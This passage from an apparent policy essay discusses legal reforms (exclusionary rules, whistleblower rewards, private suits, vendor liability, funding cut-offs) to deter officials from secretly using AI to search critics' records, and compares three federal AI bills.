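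The Wiretap Act also bars prosecutors from using illegally intercepted calls, or evidence derived from them. A similar rule for AI searches could end the mortgage case against the critic without the attorney general's help. The drawback is that some guilty people would escape punishment, but the rule would remove much of the reason to run the search.

Insiders need a reason to report a search that the logs miss. The Justice Department can dismiss a False Claims Act suit, so the engineer cannot count on the reward the Act offers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of penalties above $1 million, but after *Slaughter* the president can probably fire its commissioners. A judge could instead pay the engineer a share of what the vendor owes the victims. He would not be suing on behalf of the United States, so the constitutional objection to qui tam suits would not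 apply. Rewards might tempt people to exaggerate, or to wait while the damages grew, so the judge should be able to reduce a reward for either reason. The law would also have to protect people who report secret programmes to Congress, a reform that Forethought recommends.

### Getting victims and states into court

Congress can create the right to sue in a few sentences, but it has to do so explicitly. The law should waive sovereign immunity and let people sue the United States, the officials and the vendor if officials unlawfully searched their records. It should set a minimum award that plaintiffs can receive without proving financial loss, and deny officials qualified immunity. Courts would probably uphold all of these provisions, except against the president.

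Standing is less certain. The law should describe the wrong as prying into a person's private records. The Fourth Circuit accepted that as an injury in the Social Security case, but the Supreme Court might not.

The award also has to be large enough to deter vendors. If fifty critics each received $10,000, a vendor with a $5 million contract could treat the $500,000 total as a business expense. Congress could make the vendor pay at least three times the contract price, or $15 million here, though it would still need to cap the total for mass searches.

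To speed up cases, Congress could send them to a panel of three trial judges whose decisions can be appealed directly to the Supreme Court, as it did for challenges to a 2002 campaign finance law. This removes one round of appeals, but it delays other cases and gives judges less time to establish the facts. Courts would almost certainly accept this procedure, because Congress decides which federal courts hear which cases.

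Congress could also change what a plaintiff has to prove. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the usual test for a preliminary injunction unless Congress clearly tells them otherwise. The law could therefore declare that an unapproved search causes irreparable harm, which the Social Security plaintiffs failed to show. *CASA* interpreted a 1789 statute, so Congress could probably authorise judges to shut a system down for everyone, not only the plaintiffs. A clause that replaced the state secrets privilege with private review by a judge would be harder to defend.

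State attorneys general would be most useful against vendors. Congress already lets them sue companies on their residents' behalf under a federal law on children's online privacy, and an AI law could do the same. Any money they recover should go to the state and its residents, because a suit to collect money for the United States would invite a challenge under *Slaughter*. This would lead to more partisan suits, but the law would also have enforcers whom the president cannot dismiss.

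### Why vendors are easier to reach

An AI vendor has no sovereign immunity, and a pardon cannot cancel the damages it owes its victims. The vendor also has money, and it usually has offices in states whose prosecutors can subpoena it.

The telephone companies' best excuse for helping with warrantless wiretapping was that they had trusted official assurances. The approval scheme also removes this excuse, because a vendor could check whether Congress had approved its system. The law could therefore hold a vendor liable if it had neither an approval nor a court order. Some companies would charge more or decline government work, though O'Keefe hopes that generous funding for prototypes would attract them. Courts would have little reason to strike down this kind of liability. No clause can stop a later Congress from granting vendors retroactive immunity, as Congress did for the telephone companies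 in 2008, so quick final judgments are the best protection.

The government can also punish a vendor that refuses. Anthropic won its case in California, but the Pentagon excluded it under a second statute and stopped using its products. When the government drives out a company that refuses illegal work, a more obedient one replaces it, and the remaining vendors see what happens to those that refuse. The excluded company's employees, who might have reported an abuse, also can no longer see what the government is doing.

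Congress could bar agencies from penalising a company that refuses or reports an unapproved use of its AI, and declare that refusing does not make the company a supply-chain risk. The military would object that it needs reliable suppliers, but it would have no legitimate need for a system that Congress had banned. The protection would probably survive in court, because Congress writes the procurement laws. Enforcing it would be harder, because an agency can usually find another reason to drop a supplier.

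### Cutting off the money

Congress could also forbid spending on AI in a protected function unless an approval is in force, and make the approval lapse automatically if the log codes stop arriving or a court finds a violation. Officials who certify federal payments are personally liable for illegal ones, so they would have a reason to ask for the approval before paying the vendor.

The choice of trigger for an automatic cut-off affects whether it would survive in court. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents Congress from cancelling an executive action by a vote that isn't sent to the president for signature. *Bowsher v. Synar* makes it risky to leave the decision to the head of GAO. Using a missed deadline or a court judgment as the trigger avoids both problems. An automatic cut-off could disable a useful system in an emergency because of a technical fault, so the law would need a short grace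 period.

### The search under the amended law

With these additions, the secret search might go as follows:

1. The aides approach the vendor. Its lawyers find no approval from Congress and see that the company could owe at least $15 million. Many companies would refuse, but this one agrees.
2. The agencies' databases record that someone has pulled the tax and mortgage files of fifty people. The codes for those entries go to the court within the hour.
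3. The monitoring software alerts the court to an unapproved use. If the aides have disabled the software, the engineer can report the search to a congressional committee or a state attorney general.
4. A judge orders the agencies to produce the logs and checks them against the codes. The court then notifies the fifty people, within 90 days unless the judge allows a delay.
5. The critic sues on behalf of all fifty, using the log to show standing. The judge examines the secret material privately, then orders the aides and the vendor to stop the search and preserve the evidence.
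6. In the mortgage case, prosecutors have to show that their evidence did not come from the search. If they cannot, the judge excludes it.
7. The vendor pays damages and the engineer receives a share. The attorney general still charges nobody, and the president still pardons the aides, but they remain exposed to damages and to any state charges.

The aides could get around this. They could run a freely available model on government computers, which would leave no vendor to sue. If they had already copied the databases for some other purpose, searching the copies would create no new query record. DOGE's use of an unauthorised outside server for Social Security data suggests such copying is a realistic danger. The Supreme Court could also suspend the injunction. The amended law would make a secret search much riskier, but if the aides were careful, enforcement would still depend on somebody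 revealing the search.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The details of the FRONTIER Act below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) of the bill's July version. Trahan has since revised the bill. Some details of the SAFE AI Act come from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

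| Bill | Powers and penalties | Role for others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order; willful breaches of such orders are crimes | State attorneys general who opt in can seek the $1 million penalties; licensed private organisations assess the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Independent organisations verify models |
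| SAFE AI Act | Civil penalties; the commerce secretary can block a release; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | States can pass stronger laws |

All three bills regulate AI developers, and none is designed to stop officials from misusing AI. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would not help the critic, because the vendor's model did what the aides intended. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. An illegal search would not be excluded, but it still would not count as catastrophic, because the definition requires the same level of casualties or damage as California's SB 53. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* mentions another House draft, which would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

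The bills also give the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, new power over AI companies. A president could use an emergency order to punish a vendor that refused an illegal request. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limits this danger. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but they note that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, while the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

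The FRONTIER Act's role for state attorneys general is its feature most worth copying. States choose whether to take part, so the Act doesn't violate the constitutional rule that Congress may not order state officials to enforce federal law. If the same $1 million daily penalty applied to the secret search, a month-long search could cost the vendor $30 million.

### Vetoes, secrets and partisan suits

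A president who wants to use AI against his critics would veto this law. To override him in the new Congress, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and as many Republican senators as for an impeachment conviction. Forethought suggests using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass and can add provisions to more easily. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill in January 2021, although that bill contained much else that members wanted. Scandals can also make such laws easier to pass. Congress passed FISA after the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies.

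Another option is to have the law take effect in January 2029. Trump might have less reason to veto it, and because neither party knows who will be president then, members of both would have a reason to fear the other side's use of AI. The country would go without the law's protection for the rest of his term, but once it was in force, a future president could not repeal it without Congress.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, since many of the most dangerous uses are classified. An exemption for classified systems would make the law easy to evade, because the aides could claim it by adding a few intelligence reports to the search. The ban should apply whenever officials search the records of people in the United States, whatever other data the system holds. O'Keefe's technical office could examine secret deployments before Congress voted on them. Afterwards, a closed court could review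 the logs, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing against the government. The foreign surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers since 2015. Secret review is still a poor substitute for a public trial, and judges who hear mostly from the government may come to trust it too much.

Partisan suits are also a danger, although rules on standing would block many of them. The law could also protect a deployment that Congress had approved, unless officials went beyond the terms of the approval. O'Keefe notes that many agencies could be exempt altogether.

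The default ban would probably slow legitimate work more than lawsuits would. A detective who asks a chatbot to summarise a case file is using AI in a criminal investigation, and the exemption for narrow systems might not cover a general-purpose chatbot. If the detective had to wait for an act of Congress, both parties would soon want to repeal the law. Forethought prefers safeguards that only slightly reduce what governments can do with AI, partly because democracies have to compete with foreign rivals. Congress could do this by limiting the ban on investigative uses to systems that search for suspects among people whom no investigator already has grounds to suspect. The detective could then summarise the file without approval, but the aides would still need approval to search the records of fifty critics for crimes.
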